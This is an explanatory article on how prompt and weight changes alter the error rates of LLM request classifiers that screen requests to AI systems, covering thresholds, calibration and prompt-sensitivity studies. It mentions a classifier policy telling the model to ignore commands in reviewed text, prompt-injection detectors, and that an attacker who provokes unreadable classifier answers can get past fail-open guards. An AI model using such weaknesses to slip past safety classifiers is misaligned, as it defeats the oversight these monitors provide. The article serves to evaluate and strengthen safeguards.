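# How prompt and weight changes alter the accuracy of LLM request classifiers, and how to validate them

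## Request classifiers and the two errors they make

A request classifier is a language model that reads a request sent to an AI system and decides whether it breaks a written policy. Companies put one in front of a chatbot or coding assistant to catch requests such as those for weapons instructions or attempts to hijack the assistant. The classifier can err by letting a violating request through or by flagging a harmless one. Its operators can change the prompt, which is everything the model reads besides the request (instructions, policy, examples, output format), or the weights, which are the learned numbers inside the model. Either change can affect how often each error happens.

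### From request to action

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a classifier that keeps secrets out of AI coding agents, which are programs that write and run code on a developer's instructions. If a developer pastes in an error message that contains a live password, for example, a small program intercepts the text before it reaches the agent and sends it to a classifier model with a policy file. The 106-line file contains instructions on how to answer (and to ignore any commands in the text under review), eight categories of sensitive material, criteria for each decision and twelve worked examples. The model replies in JSON, a standard data format, with a decision of ALLOW, BLOCK or REVIEW and the categories that apply. The program then acts on the decision, typically in under a second.

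Behind the one-word decision there is a number. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so software can look at the point where the answer is due and read off how probable each label was. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of content moderators, works with the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

score = log [ P(violating) / P(benign) ]

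At a score of 0, the two labels are equally probable. A probability of 80% for "violating" gives a score of about 1.4, and 90% gives about 2.2. The software flags a request if its score is above a threshold. Choosing the more likely label is the same as setting the threshold at 0. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold to 2. A request with an 80% probability of "violating" then goes through, even though the model's output hasn't changed.

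Many classifiers don't provide a score threshold that operators can adjust. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, takes a score from only one of the specialised guards it compares, Google's ShieldGemma, and extracts the others' verdicts from generated text. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt oss safeguard* leaves the score field empty for that model, which returns only a verdict. To change the balance of errors in a verdict-only classifier, an operator has to edit its prompt or weights.

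Developers separately choose whether the system refuses a flagged request, passes it to a weaker model or queues it for a person. Anthropic reroutes flagged biology requests from its Fable 5 model to a less capable one, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), and blocks attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning outright, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Depending on this choice, a false alarm might leave the user with no answer, give them a slightly worse one or take up a minute of a reviewer's time.

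### Three ways to build one

The quickest way to build a request classifier is to prompt a general chat model. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines the classifier as a function f(p, x), where f is the model, p is the prompt and x is the request, and the output is 1 for block or 0 for pass. Changing p creates a new classifier even if f stays the same. A prompt change can mean rewording an instruction, adding a rule, swapping an example or asking for JSON instead of a single digit. A weight change usually means switching to another model or a newer release of the same one.

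A policy-reading guard is a guard model (a language model trained specifically to classify requests or responses for safety) that has learned to apply whatever policy its prompt contains. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the model inside PolicyGuard. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe one such training set, which has 10,939 examples with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some examples come in pairs with the same recorded interaction but a different permission or exception in the policy, which changes the right answer. A model that has only memorised what harmful text looks like will get one of the pair wrong. For this type of guard, changing the prompt means supplying a new or reworded policy, and changing the weights means more training, compression or a different base model.

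A fixed-policy guard stores its policy in its weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company built its older moderation classifiers this way. People label thousands of examples under the policy, and the classifier infers the rules from those labels without being given the policy's text. Changing the policy therefore requires new labels and more training, which changes the weights. The prompt is mostly a fixed template around the request. If a vendor runs the guard, the vendor can also change the weights on its own schedule. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns customers that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibration.

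Adding new rules to a fixed-policy guard's prompt does not turn it into a policy-reading guard. Feng and colleagues tested this on DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations that each come with their own policy. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which keeps its trained categories whatever the prompt contains, missed 261 of the 267 violations (98%). DynaGuard-8B, a policy-reading guard, missed 31%, and GPT-5.2, a general model with a prompt, missed 25%. These are judgments of whole conversations, so the percentages don't carry over to single requests, but the reason Qwen3Guard failed should. Even a guard built to accept custom policies may apply them badly. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a guard whose users can add a policy at run time, and it missed 78% of violations on the same conversations, with unreadable answers counted as errors.

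Fixed-policy guards are still used because they are fast and cheap to run, and because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In some domains, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select content that might be relevant and a larger reasoning model to review only that content. The larger model never reviews violations that the small classifiers miss, so the combined system can't have a lower miss rate than its first stage.

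### Miss rate, false-positive rate and precision

For example, a service might receive a million requests a day, 0.1% of which violate the policy, and use a classifier that misses 10% of violations and flags 1% of benign requests.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violating** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Benign** | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

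The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of violating requests that the classifier lets through, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that it flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Some papers instead report the complements of these rates, recall (the share of violations caught, here 90%) and specificity (the share of benign requests that pass, here 99%). Prevalence is the share of all requests that are violations, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are violations, here 900 of 10,890, or about 8%.

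Each error rate comes from a single row of the table, so the mix of traffic doesn't affect it, provided the kinds of violating and benign requests stay the same. Precision comes from a column and mixes the rows. With prevalence π, miss rate m and false-positive rate f,

precision = π(1 − m) / [ π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f ]

When prevalence π is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate f. If a prompt edit raises f from 1% to 2% and leaves the miss rate unchanged, false alarms rise from 9,990 to 19,980 a day and precision falls from 8.3% to about 4%. In a test set with 1,000 benign requests, the same edit would add ten mistakes. Eliminating every miss would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Halving prevalence would lower precision to about 4% with no change to the classifier.

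Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless at this prevalence, because a classifier that never flags anything scores 99.9%, higher than the 99.0% scored by the classifier in the table.

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of violations than real traffic does, so precision measured on them is higher than it will be in use. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions), calculates this effect for a small fine-tuned detector at a fixed threshold. The detector's precision is 89% when one input in ten is an attack, 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand. PolicyGuard's precision would fall in the same way. On 927 test prompts, about 40% of them sensitive, it missed 13 sensitive prompts and raised 17 false alarms, a precision of 95%. If only one prompt in a thousand were sensitive,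 the same error rates would give a precision of about 3%.

Measurements on live traffic are rarer. *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier, cites precision figures from real user traffic in which a few percent of inputs were harmful. One small Qwen3Guard model had 11.4% precision, and Bielik Guard, a Polish guard, had 77.7%. Baszta's own test sets include one that is 43.7% harmful and one that is entirely harmful. A guard that flags many inputs does well on these sets, and false alarms are impossible on the second. Part of the gap on live traffic may come from the policies rather than the models, since Qwen3Guard also covers categories, such as privacy, that the Polish scheme leaves out.

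Two classifiers can also reach the same accuracy by opposite routes. Hu tested moderators on about 1,400 posts, requests and replies, half of them harmful. Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini came out close on accuracy, at 83% and 85%. But Gemma flagged 27% of the benign items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% and missed 25%. To choose between such models Hu uses a cost,

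R = (1 − π)f + πλm

where λ is the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. On Hu's balanced items Gemma is the cheaper choice once a miss costs about 1.2 false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, if the same error rates held, a miss would have to cost more than 1,200. For some harms, a biological weapon for instance, that may be a perfectly sensible valuation, but somebody has to make it, and an accuracy figure leaves it out.

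### When the software cannot read the answer

The two-by-two table covers only answers that are labels. A model that generates text can also return broken JSON, a refusal, an explanation cut off by the length limit before the verdict, or nothing because the call timed out. The software turns text into a label with a parser, often a simple pattern match. The parser in *Safety Context Injection* (2026) looks for phrases of the form "Safety: Unsafe". RePolicy's parsers read only the designated verdict field, so a stray "unsafe" in the model's explanation can't affect the label.

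The share of unreadable outputs varies widely. Hu found 2 in 8,388. Park and colleagues found that 93 of PolicyGuard's 927 replies were not valid JSON, though a looser extraction step recovered a decision from them. Feng and colleagues counted between 0 and 139 invalid outputs per 1,000, depending on the model. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in yes/no judgments, 7% of 84,088 answers were unreadable, and the share for one model was 28%.

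When a classifier fails to return a usable verdict, the system must still block the request or let it through. PolicyGuard blocks on any timeout, network failure or unreadable reply, and Mozilla.ai's wrapper for gpt-oss-safeguard also rejects the input when it can't parse a verdict. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library records a check that fails to run as not triggered and lets the request continue. Developers can turn on a strict mode that raises an error instead. Letting the request through is common and can be accidental. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where open-source agent programs call a language model and found 128 where a default or a failure passes as a normal result. They also describe a topic check that treats any model reply that doesn't begin with "No" as approval, including refusals.

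Suppose the classifier in the earlier example gives unreadable answers to 2% of violating requests and 2% of benign requests, and performs as before on the rest.

| | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers readable | 10% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Unreadable means allow | 11.8% | 0.98% | 882 | 9,790 | 8.3% |
| Unreadable means block | 9.8% | 2.98% | 902 | 29,770 | 2.9% |

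Blocking requests that get unreadable answers, instead of allowing them, catches 20 more violations a day and adds 19,980 false alarms. Blocking catches more if the unreadable answers are concentrated among violations. For example, a model that tends to refuse harmful requests instead of labelling them might give unreadable answers to 20% of violations, and the miss rate would then be 28% under allow and 8% under block. An attacker who learns to provoke unreadable answers can get past any classifier that allows by default. Sending unreadable cases to a person, as *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) does in simulations of medical triage, avoids choosing between the two defaults but requires a review queue, which in this example would grow by 20,000 requests a day.

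Researchers measuring a classifier also have to decide how to count invalid answers, and their methods differ. Feng and colleagues count an invalid answer as a miss on a violating item and as a false alarm on a compliant one. A deployed system's default would treat both items the same way, so this convention overstates one of the two error rates. Dropping invalid answers is sound only if they occur at random, and in *AMEL* they varied with the experimental condition. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) recomputes its results with unreadable verdicts excluded, counted as safe, and counted as harmful. The average swing in results between judge prompts was 11.5 percentage points when these verdicts were excluded or counted as safe and 13.7 when they were counted as harmful, but for one of the models under test it rose from about 4 to almost 9. *Are LLM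 Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a range, with unreadable answers dropped at one end and all counted as changed verdicts at the other. A range is probably the most honest option when failures are frequent, as they were for one judge in that paper, which had malformed JSON in 153 of 735 comparisons.

A prompt edit that affects only the output format can therefore change both error rates without changing the model's judgment of the requests. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), which studies this problem in security log classification, notes that a parsing failure produces no error signal. The evaluation script still finishes and prints an accuracy figure, and only someone who reads the raw outputs will find out that the parser discarded correct answers.

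## Why a small edit can move both error rates

An edit can change the scores as well as the output format. Its effect on the two error rates then depends on how it moves the scores of benign and violating requests. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse human judgments, gives a simple model of this. It separates a judge's ability to distinguish two classes from the judge's tendency to give one answer rather than the other.

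### Two bell curves and a threshold

Suppose the scores of benign requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of −4, and the scores of violating requests follow one with a mean of 3. Both have a standard deviation of 2, and the software flags any score above 0. The threshold then lies 2 standard deviations above the benign mean and 1.5 below the violating mean, so

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2) = 2.3%

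miss rate = Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, here 7/2 = 3.5. The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the means up to the threshold, in the same units. The midpoint is −0.5, so c is 0.25, and a positive value means a classifier that leans towards letting requests through. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, gives formulas for both. With miss rate m, false-positive rate f and z as the inverse of Φ, they are

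d′ = z(1 − m) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(1 − m) + z(f)]

An evaluator can therefore estimate both numbers from the error rates alone, provided the bell-curve assumption holds.

### Shift, rescaling and noise

A sentence urging caution might add 1 to every score. The means become −3 and 4, and the two error rates swap values. Sensitivity stays at 3.5, and the operator can restore every original decision by raising the threshold to 1.

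An edit might instead multiply every score by the same positive constant. Every score keeps its sign, so no decision changes at a threshold of 0, but decisions can change at other thresholds. At a threshold of 2, for example, the original classifier misses 31% of violations. If a model update halves every score, the classifier misses 69% at that threshold, and halving the threshold too returns the miss rate to 31%.

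Many edits also raise some scores and lower others for reasons unrelated to whether the request violates the policy. Suppose an edit adds independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard deviation of each bell curve grows from 2 to √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, and both error rates rise.

| Edit | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 6.7% | 3.5 |
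| Add 1 to every score | 6.7% | 2.3% | 3.5 |
| Multiply every score by a positive constant | 2.3% | 6.7% | 3.5 |
| Add noise with standard deviation 1.5 | 5.5% | 11.5% | 2.8 |

Moving the threshold can't restore both error rates after an edit adds noise. Raising it to 1 brings the false-positive rate back to 2.3%, but the miss rate climbs to 21%. Lowering it to −0.75 brings the miss rate back to its original level but raises the false-positive rate to 9.7%. Conversely, an edit that removes noise, perhaps by clarifying an ambiguous rule, can lower both rates.

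Real edits mix these effects. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and varied one sentence of the prompt to say that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI. Often a model gave nearly every text the same answer, which makes criterion and sensitivity hard to measure. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, the criterion always moved reliably, but sensitivity did so in only 3. In base models, which have had no training as assistants, changing the sentence moved the scores of all texts by nearly the same amount, with a standard deviation across texts of at most 0.33. After assistant training, the standard deviation reached 3.14, about twice the noise in the worked example, but those models' scores were also more spread out to begin with, so the disturbance was smaller in relative terms. Judging authorship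 is a different task from judging safety, but prompted chat models have also had assistant training.

An instruction that seems only to shift a classifier's scores can also change how it ranks requests. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) told QwQ-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, to output "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. For each version of the prompt, they measured recall at the threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate, which cancels any uniform shift in scores. Recall on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, still rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, so the instruction must have changed the ranking.

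### Flips that cancel

A request flips when its label differs between two versions of the classifier. Adding 1 to every score flips only requests that scored between −1 and 0, which are 4.4% of each group, and all of them go from unflagged to flagged. With noise, requests farther from the threshold are less likely to flip. In the worked example, a request that scored 0.5 has a 37% chance of flipping, and one that scored 3 has a 2.3% chance. The same reasoning applies to small disturbances of the weights, such as those from compression.

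Noise flips the classifier's decisions in both directions. Out of 10,000 violating requests, the noisy version misses 687 that the original caught and catches 204 that the original missed. The change in the miss rate reflects only the net increase of 483 misses.

The flips can even cancel completely, leaving both error rates unchanged. Part of each score may depend on how well the prompt's wording happens to suit that request. A new wording could replace that part with a new random draw from the same distribution, so that each bell curve keeps its mean and width. If the old and new scores correlate at 0.8 within each group, then out of 10,000 violating requests the new version misses 319 that the old one caught and catches 319 that the old one missed. Out of 10,000 benign requests, it flags 129 that used to pass and passes 129 that used to be flagged.

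Rewording a prompt can shift a classifier's scores enough to change both error rates. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) reports that the "unsafe" probability of the same input varied across 15 rewordings with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. Comparing only error totals could make an edit seem to have no effect, even though the new misses might all belong to the most dangerous category. A paired comparison, in which both versions classify the same requests, shows which classifications changed.

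### The threshold that minimises cost

Hu's formula for the cost at prevalence π when one miss is worth λ false alarms, R = (1 − π)f + πλm, also tells an operator where to put the threshold t. Raising the threshold a little removes some false alarms, in proportion to the height of the benign curve at that point, g₀(t). It also adds misses, in proportion to the height of the violating curve, g₁(t). At the cheapest threshold the saving and the loss are equal:

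(1 − π) g₀(t) = πλ g₁(t)

For two normal curves with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same standard deviation σ, the logarithm of g₁(t)/g₀(t) is a straight line in t. Solving for t gives

t* = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + [σ² / (μ₁ − μ₀)] × log[ (1 − π) / (πλ) ]

The first term is the midpoint between the means. The second raises the threshold when violations are rare and lowers it when misses are expensive. With the original bell curves and a prevalence of 0.1%, the results are:

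| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.01% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 416 | 0 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 999 | −0.5 | 4.0% | 4.0% |

An operator who leaves this classifier at the default threshold of 0 in effect counts one miss as heavily as 416 false alarms.

The formula also shows why an edit calls for a new threshold. If a miss is as harmful as 100 false alarms, the original classifier at its best threshold has an expected harm equivalent to about 21,800 false alarms per million requests. If an edit adds the noise described above and the threshold stays the same, the expected harm rises to 46,100. Moving the threshold to 1.6, the best value for the noisy version, lowers it only to 41,300, which reverses about a fifth of the increase.

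### Calibration and temperature

Operators rarely know the two bell curves, and many instead set thresholds on the model's stated probability. This works if the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the requests it rates as 90% likely to be violations are violations. The rule that minimizes expected harm from errors is then to flag a request whenever λp is greater than 1 − p, where p is its probability of being a violation. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, this means flagging every request with a probability above about 1%.

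But calibration depends on prevalence. In the worked example, a score of 3 corresponds to a stated probability of 95%. Of the requests with that score, 99.8% are violations in a test set that is half violations, but only 31% are in traffic where 0.1% of requests are violations. An operator who checks calibration on a balanced benchmark therefore learns little about how well calibrated the classifier is on live traffic.

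Expected calibration error is the usual measure of miscalibration. An evaluator sorts decisions into bins by the model's confidence in its chosen label, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size. The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by a positive constant T fitted on labelled examples. A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%. Dividing by T can't change a score's sign, so decisions made with a 50% threshold stay the same.

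Hu fitted temperatures to six general-purpose models and cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A raw probability of 99% becomes 85% at the lowest temperature and 62% at the highest. If an operator swaps one such model for another but keeps a rule such as "flag above 99%", the same threshold now corresponds to much weaker or stronger evidence.

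A threshold can miss its target error rate on new data even when the classifier hasn't changed. Weng and colleagues set thresholds for their image classifiers to allow 5% false positives on one dataset. On a second dataset, the same models, prompts and thresholds gave average false-positive rates of 16% to 17%.

### How well real guard scores fit the model

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on twelve datasets, computing each score from the probabilities of the label tokens. Six of the models classify requests, and their average calibration error on that task ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard.

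One of their experiments in effect tests the shift by giving each guard a single space in place of a request, to measure which way the guard leans when there is nothing to judge. WildGuard gave the space a 99.5% probability of being safe, a score of −5.3. Aegis Defensive, a stricter guard from Nvidia, gave it 29.4%, a score of 0.9. A method called contextual calibration subtracts the space's score from the score of every request, which raises all of WildGuard's scores by 5.3 and lowers all of Aegis Defensive's by 0.9.

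The results fit a uniform shift. WildGuard's calibration error fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, and rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, which is about two-thirds benign. Aegis Defensive's calibration error instead rose from 50.5% to 58.7% on HarmBench and fell from 30.2% to 15.6% on the OpenAI set.

The bell-curve model is worse at predicting where the mistakes fall. With the worked example's curves and a balanced test set, only about 0.4% of decisions made with over 90% confidence are wrong, because nearly all mistakes are close to the threshold. But Liu and colleagues found that on one large set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each made most of their decisions with 90% to 100% confidence and had a calibration error of about 20%. A calibration error that large very likely means that many of the confident decisions were wrong.

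A likely reason is that violating requests fall into two groups, rather than forming a single bell curve of scores. A guard recognises some violations and scores them high, but scores others much like benign requests. The original Llama Guard had a calibration error of 9% on OpenAI's set and 68% on HarmBench. Since every HarmBench prompt is harmful, an error of 68% means the guard confidently let most of them through. Hu found an extreme case in ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm. It missed half of the harmful items across six benchmarks. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the unrecognised violations would also flag many benign requests. An edit that teaches the classifier a missing category could raise the scores of that whole category at once, including requests far below the threshold.

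Temperature scaling results also suggest that guard scores are not simply too large by a constant factor. If they were, a temperature fitted on one dataset should work on others. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others, and the average error barely changed for Llama Guard 3 (16.1% before and after) or WildGuard (14.4% to 14.0%). Hu's much larger gains came from different models, with the temperature fitted and tested on two halves of the same pool of items.

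### Classifiers that reason or return only a label

In the bell-curve model, a classifier with higher sensitivity catches more violations at every false-positive rate, but this rule fails when the classifier reasons before answering. Chegini and colleagues ran a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B safety classifier with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy, but at a 1% false-positive rate the classifier caught 13.8% of violations with reasoning and 40.0% without it. Reasoning pushed scores to the extremes, even when the classifier was wrong. In one example from a related test, the "unsafe" probability of a harmless input rose from 9% to 99% during reasoning. A few benign requests with very high scores are enough to push a strict threshold above the scores of most violations.

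In one extreme case, 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores, expressed as probabilities, were pinned at 0 or 1, leaving almost no range in which to set a threshold (Na, 2026, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*). Temperature scaling doesn't help, because recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how the scores rank the requests, and rescaling preserves the ranking (Na, 2026, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*).

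Hu could not get a score from gpt-5.4-mini because OpenAI's interface does not return the label probabilities. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute, since models tend to reuse a few round numbers, which leaves few places to set a threshold. When Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B without reasoning, recall at a 1% false-positive rate averaged 10.0% and was zero on several datasets, compared with an average of 30.6% from token probabilities.

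If a classifier outputs only verdicts, an evaluator can still estimate d′ and c from the two error rates, which gives some idea of whether an edit mainly shifted the underlying scores or made them noisier. But undoing even a pure shift then requires another edit, which may add its own noise.

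## Experiments that reword the prompt and keep the rules

Two prompts that state the same rules should lead a classifier to the same decisions. However, Sclar and colleagues (2024) reported that language models are sensitive to capitalisation and white space in the prompt, and recommended giving results for a range of plausible formats. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) warns that the same sensitivity could make content moderation inconsistent. Later tests of safety classifiers also found this sensitivity, though its size differed enormously between models.

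### Twelve prompts for one judge

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang used twelve different prompts to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether a chat model's response to a harmful request was itself harmful. The responses came from six target models, each answering the 400 requests in HarmBench. All twelve prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour, and asked for a verdict in JSON.

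The design was factorial, meaning that Zhang crossed every option on one dimension with every option on the other to measure their effects separately. Half the prompts told the judge to break the response into claims and assess each one, and half asked for a single overall assessment. Half gave the judge an expert persona and half did not. Zhang then wrote each of the four combinations in three different wordings. For DeepSeek V3, the target model with the highest rates, the judge called these shares of responses harmful:

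| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim by claim, persona** | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| **Claim by claim, no persona** | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| **Overall, persona** | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| **Overall, no persona** | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

The full range is 24.2 percentage points, and the top row, where only the surface wording changes, spans 20.1 points. Across the six targets, the range averaged 13.4 points (an appendix gives 11.5, with no explanation for the difference). The dimensions Zhang set out to study had much smaller effects. Overall assessment raised the average harmful rate by about 3 points over claim-by-claim assessment, and dropping the persona raised it by 1.5.

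It is unclear which part of the wording caused this. Zhang points to the personas, since the third wording describes a "seasoned content safety specialist" and the first a "senior AI safety evaluator". But the third wording gave high rates without a persona too. Across all six targets, the four prompts with the third wording gave an average harmful rate of 17%, compared with 10% for the other eight. The effect of the wording also undermines a second experiment, in which Zhang spread the prompts over three judge models and GLM-5 looked the strictest. GLM-5 had received all the prompts with the third wording, which had also made Sonnet stricter.

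Copyright requests account for much of the variation between prompts. The harmful rate on the 100 copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, enough by itself to move the overall rate by about 10 points. The range was 5.4 points for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological weapons, 3.5 for cybercrime and zero for harassment, where the judge labeled no responses harmful under any prompt. Whether a close paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful is debatable, and the prompt's wording probably matters most for such cases. The small range for weapons is only mildly reassuring, because the judge labeled just 5.5% of those responses harmful and few may have been borderline.

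Zhang's experiment is limited evidence about request classifiers because its judge read responses, and a policy for requests has different borderline cases. The experiment also had no correct labels, so it can't show whether 13% or 37% is closer to the truth for DeepSeek V3, or whether a stricter wording caught more violations or raised more false alarms.

### Paraphrases with correct labels

As part of Safety-Flag, Hu ran a smaller prompt test on four small open models, using labelled items so that false positives and misses could be measured separately. The items came in three sets of about 200, roughly half of them harmful. XSTest contains requests, including harmless ones that look dangerous. WildGuard also contains requests, and Ethics contains descriptions of moral and immoral actions. The original prompt asked the model to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it. Hu then reworded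 the instruction and, in a separate condition, swapped the two letters. Each cell below gives the false-positive rate followed by the miss rate.

| Model | Set | Original | Paraphrase | Letters exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | XSTest | 97% / 0% | 49% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
| | Ethics | 100% / 0% | 93% / 3% | 42% / 17% |
| | WildGuard | 68% / 21% | 45% / 24% | 36% / 12% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | XSTest | 21% / 0% | 24% / 0% | 16% / 3% |
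| | Ethics | 12% / 47% | 12% / 51% | 20% / 25% |
| | WildGuard | 12% / 27% | 13% / 30% | 6% / 33% |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | XSTest | 34% / 0% | 35% / 0% | 14% / 0% |
| | Ethics | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| | WildGuard | 25% / 12% | 30% / 7% | 6% / 30% |
| **OLMo-2-7B** | XSTest | 9% / 16% | 14% / 4% | 5% / 25% |
| | Ethics | 3% / 80% | 6% / 50% | 73% / 2% |
| | WildGuard | 5% / 33% | 17% / 24% | 31% / 9% |

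Hu summarises each cell by its direction of error, which depends on whether the false-positive rate or the miss rate is larger. The paraphrase preserved the direction in 11 of the 12 cells, the exception being OLMo on XSTest. An operator who checks only the direction can miss large changes in these rates. Llama still counts as an over-flagger on XSTest after its false-positive rate falls from 97% to 49%, and OLMo still counts as an under-flagger on Ethics after its miss rate falls from 80% to 50%.

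The paraphrase moved no error rate for the other two models, Qwen and Gemma, by more than 5 points. Each rate is based on about 100 items, so changes that small may be chance. The effect of a rewording thus depends heavily on the model, and a test on one model is weak evidence about another.

The paraphrase made Llama less inclined to flag requests and also, apparently, better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. Llama's WildGuard rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.3 with the original prompt and 0.8 with the paraphrase, and a criterion (c) of −0.6 and −0.3 respectively, although these estimates are rough. OLMo's sensitivity on the same set fell from 2.1 to 1.7.

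### Answer letters and answer order

Swapping the letters reversed the direction of error in four cells, all for Gemma and OLMo. In the largest reversal, OLMo went from missing 80% of harmful items on Ethics to missing 2%, while its false-positive rate rose from 3% to 73%. Across the four cells, the criterion moved by 0.8 to 2.7 and sensitivity by at most about 0.4. The swap was therefore close to a uniform shift, which an operator could in principle undo by adjusting the threshold.

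A preference for one letter or position would produce this pattern. OLMo leaned towards (B) whichever decision (B) stood for, and Gemma leaned towards (A). If the preference adds a constant b to the score when (A) means "flag", it subtracts b when (B) does:

original score = s + b

exchanged score = s − b

Averaging the two scores removes a constant preference and leaves s, the score without it, but requires a second call to the model. An operator who swaps the options while tidying a prompt, without averaging, shifts every score by 2b.

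A model's benchmark results may partly reflect this kind of preference rather than its judgment. Llama had the lowest accuracy of the models Hu ranked, but swapping the letters raised its accuracy on these three sets from about 52% to 76%.

Models built for classification can have the same weakness. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that Laya, a model made to choose between options without writing text word by word, changed 25.8% of its answers when only the order of the options changed. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples with shuffled options cut this to 7.2%. Adapting the model to a layout that processes the options in parallel cut it to 0.5%.

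### Layout and file format

Palla and colleagues used 2,115 actual user requests for playlists, labelled by moderators at a large music platform. GPT-4o-mini assigned each request to a category such as hate, self-harm, jailbreak or "not violating". The researchers rewrote the policy text with altered punctuation, with bullet points and sections, more concisely, more verbosely, and in a style meant for human annotators. The model was most accurate with the version that had bullet points and sections, and least accurate with the verbose one. Its accuracy also varied when they supplied the policy as XML, YAML or JSON instead of plain text.

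Their most useful comparison is between the repunctuated policy and the concise one, which averaged 78.90% and 78.97% over five runs each, a difference well within chance variation. Yet accuracy on individual categories differed between the two, and some requests received different labels. The score model predicts label changes like these, which cancel out in the overall accuracy.

However, accuracy over several categories doesn't distinguish harmful requests the classifier misses from those it puts in the wrong harmful category. A hateful request that the model labels "harm" counts as an error here, even though a deployed system would still have flagged it. The verbose version also described the policy in more detail, so its low accuracy may not be due to style alone.

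### Rewrites on 2026 models

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* is the closest replication on recent models. Its judges read a record of an AI agent's actions together with a written policy. The researchers had a language model rewrite the policy in ways that should not affect any verdict. Three annotators all had to agree that each rewrite preserved six properties, including the policy's scope, exceptions and default decision. Each judge also read the original policy three times, and the researchers subtracted the disagreement between those identical runs from the share of verdicts that a rewrite flipped. The last three columns below show the result in percentage points.

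| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Sentence structure | Word choice | Exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| **GPT-5.6-sol** | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

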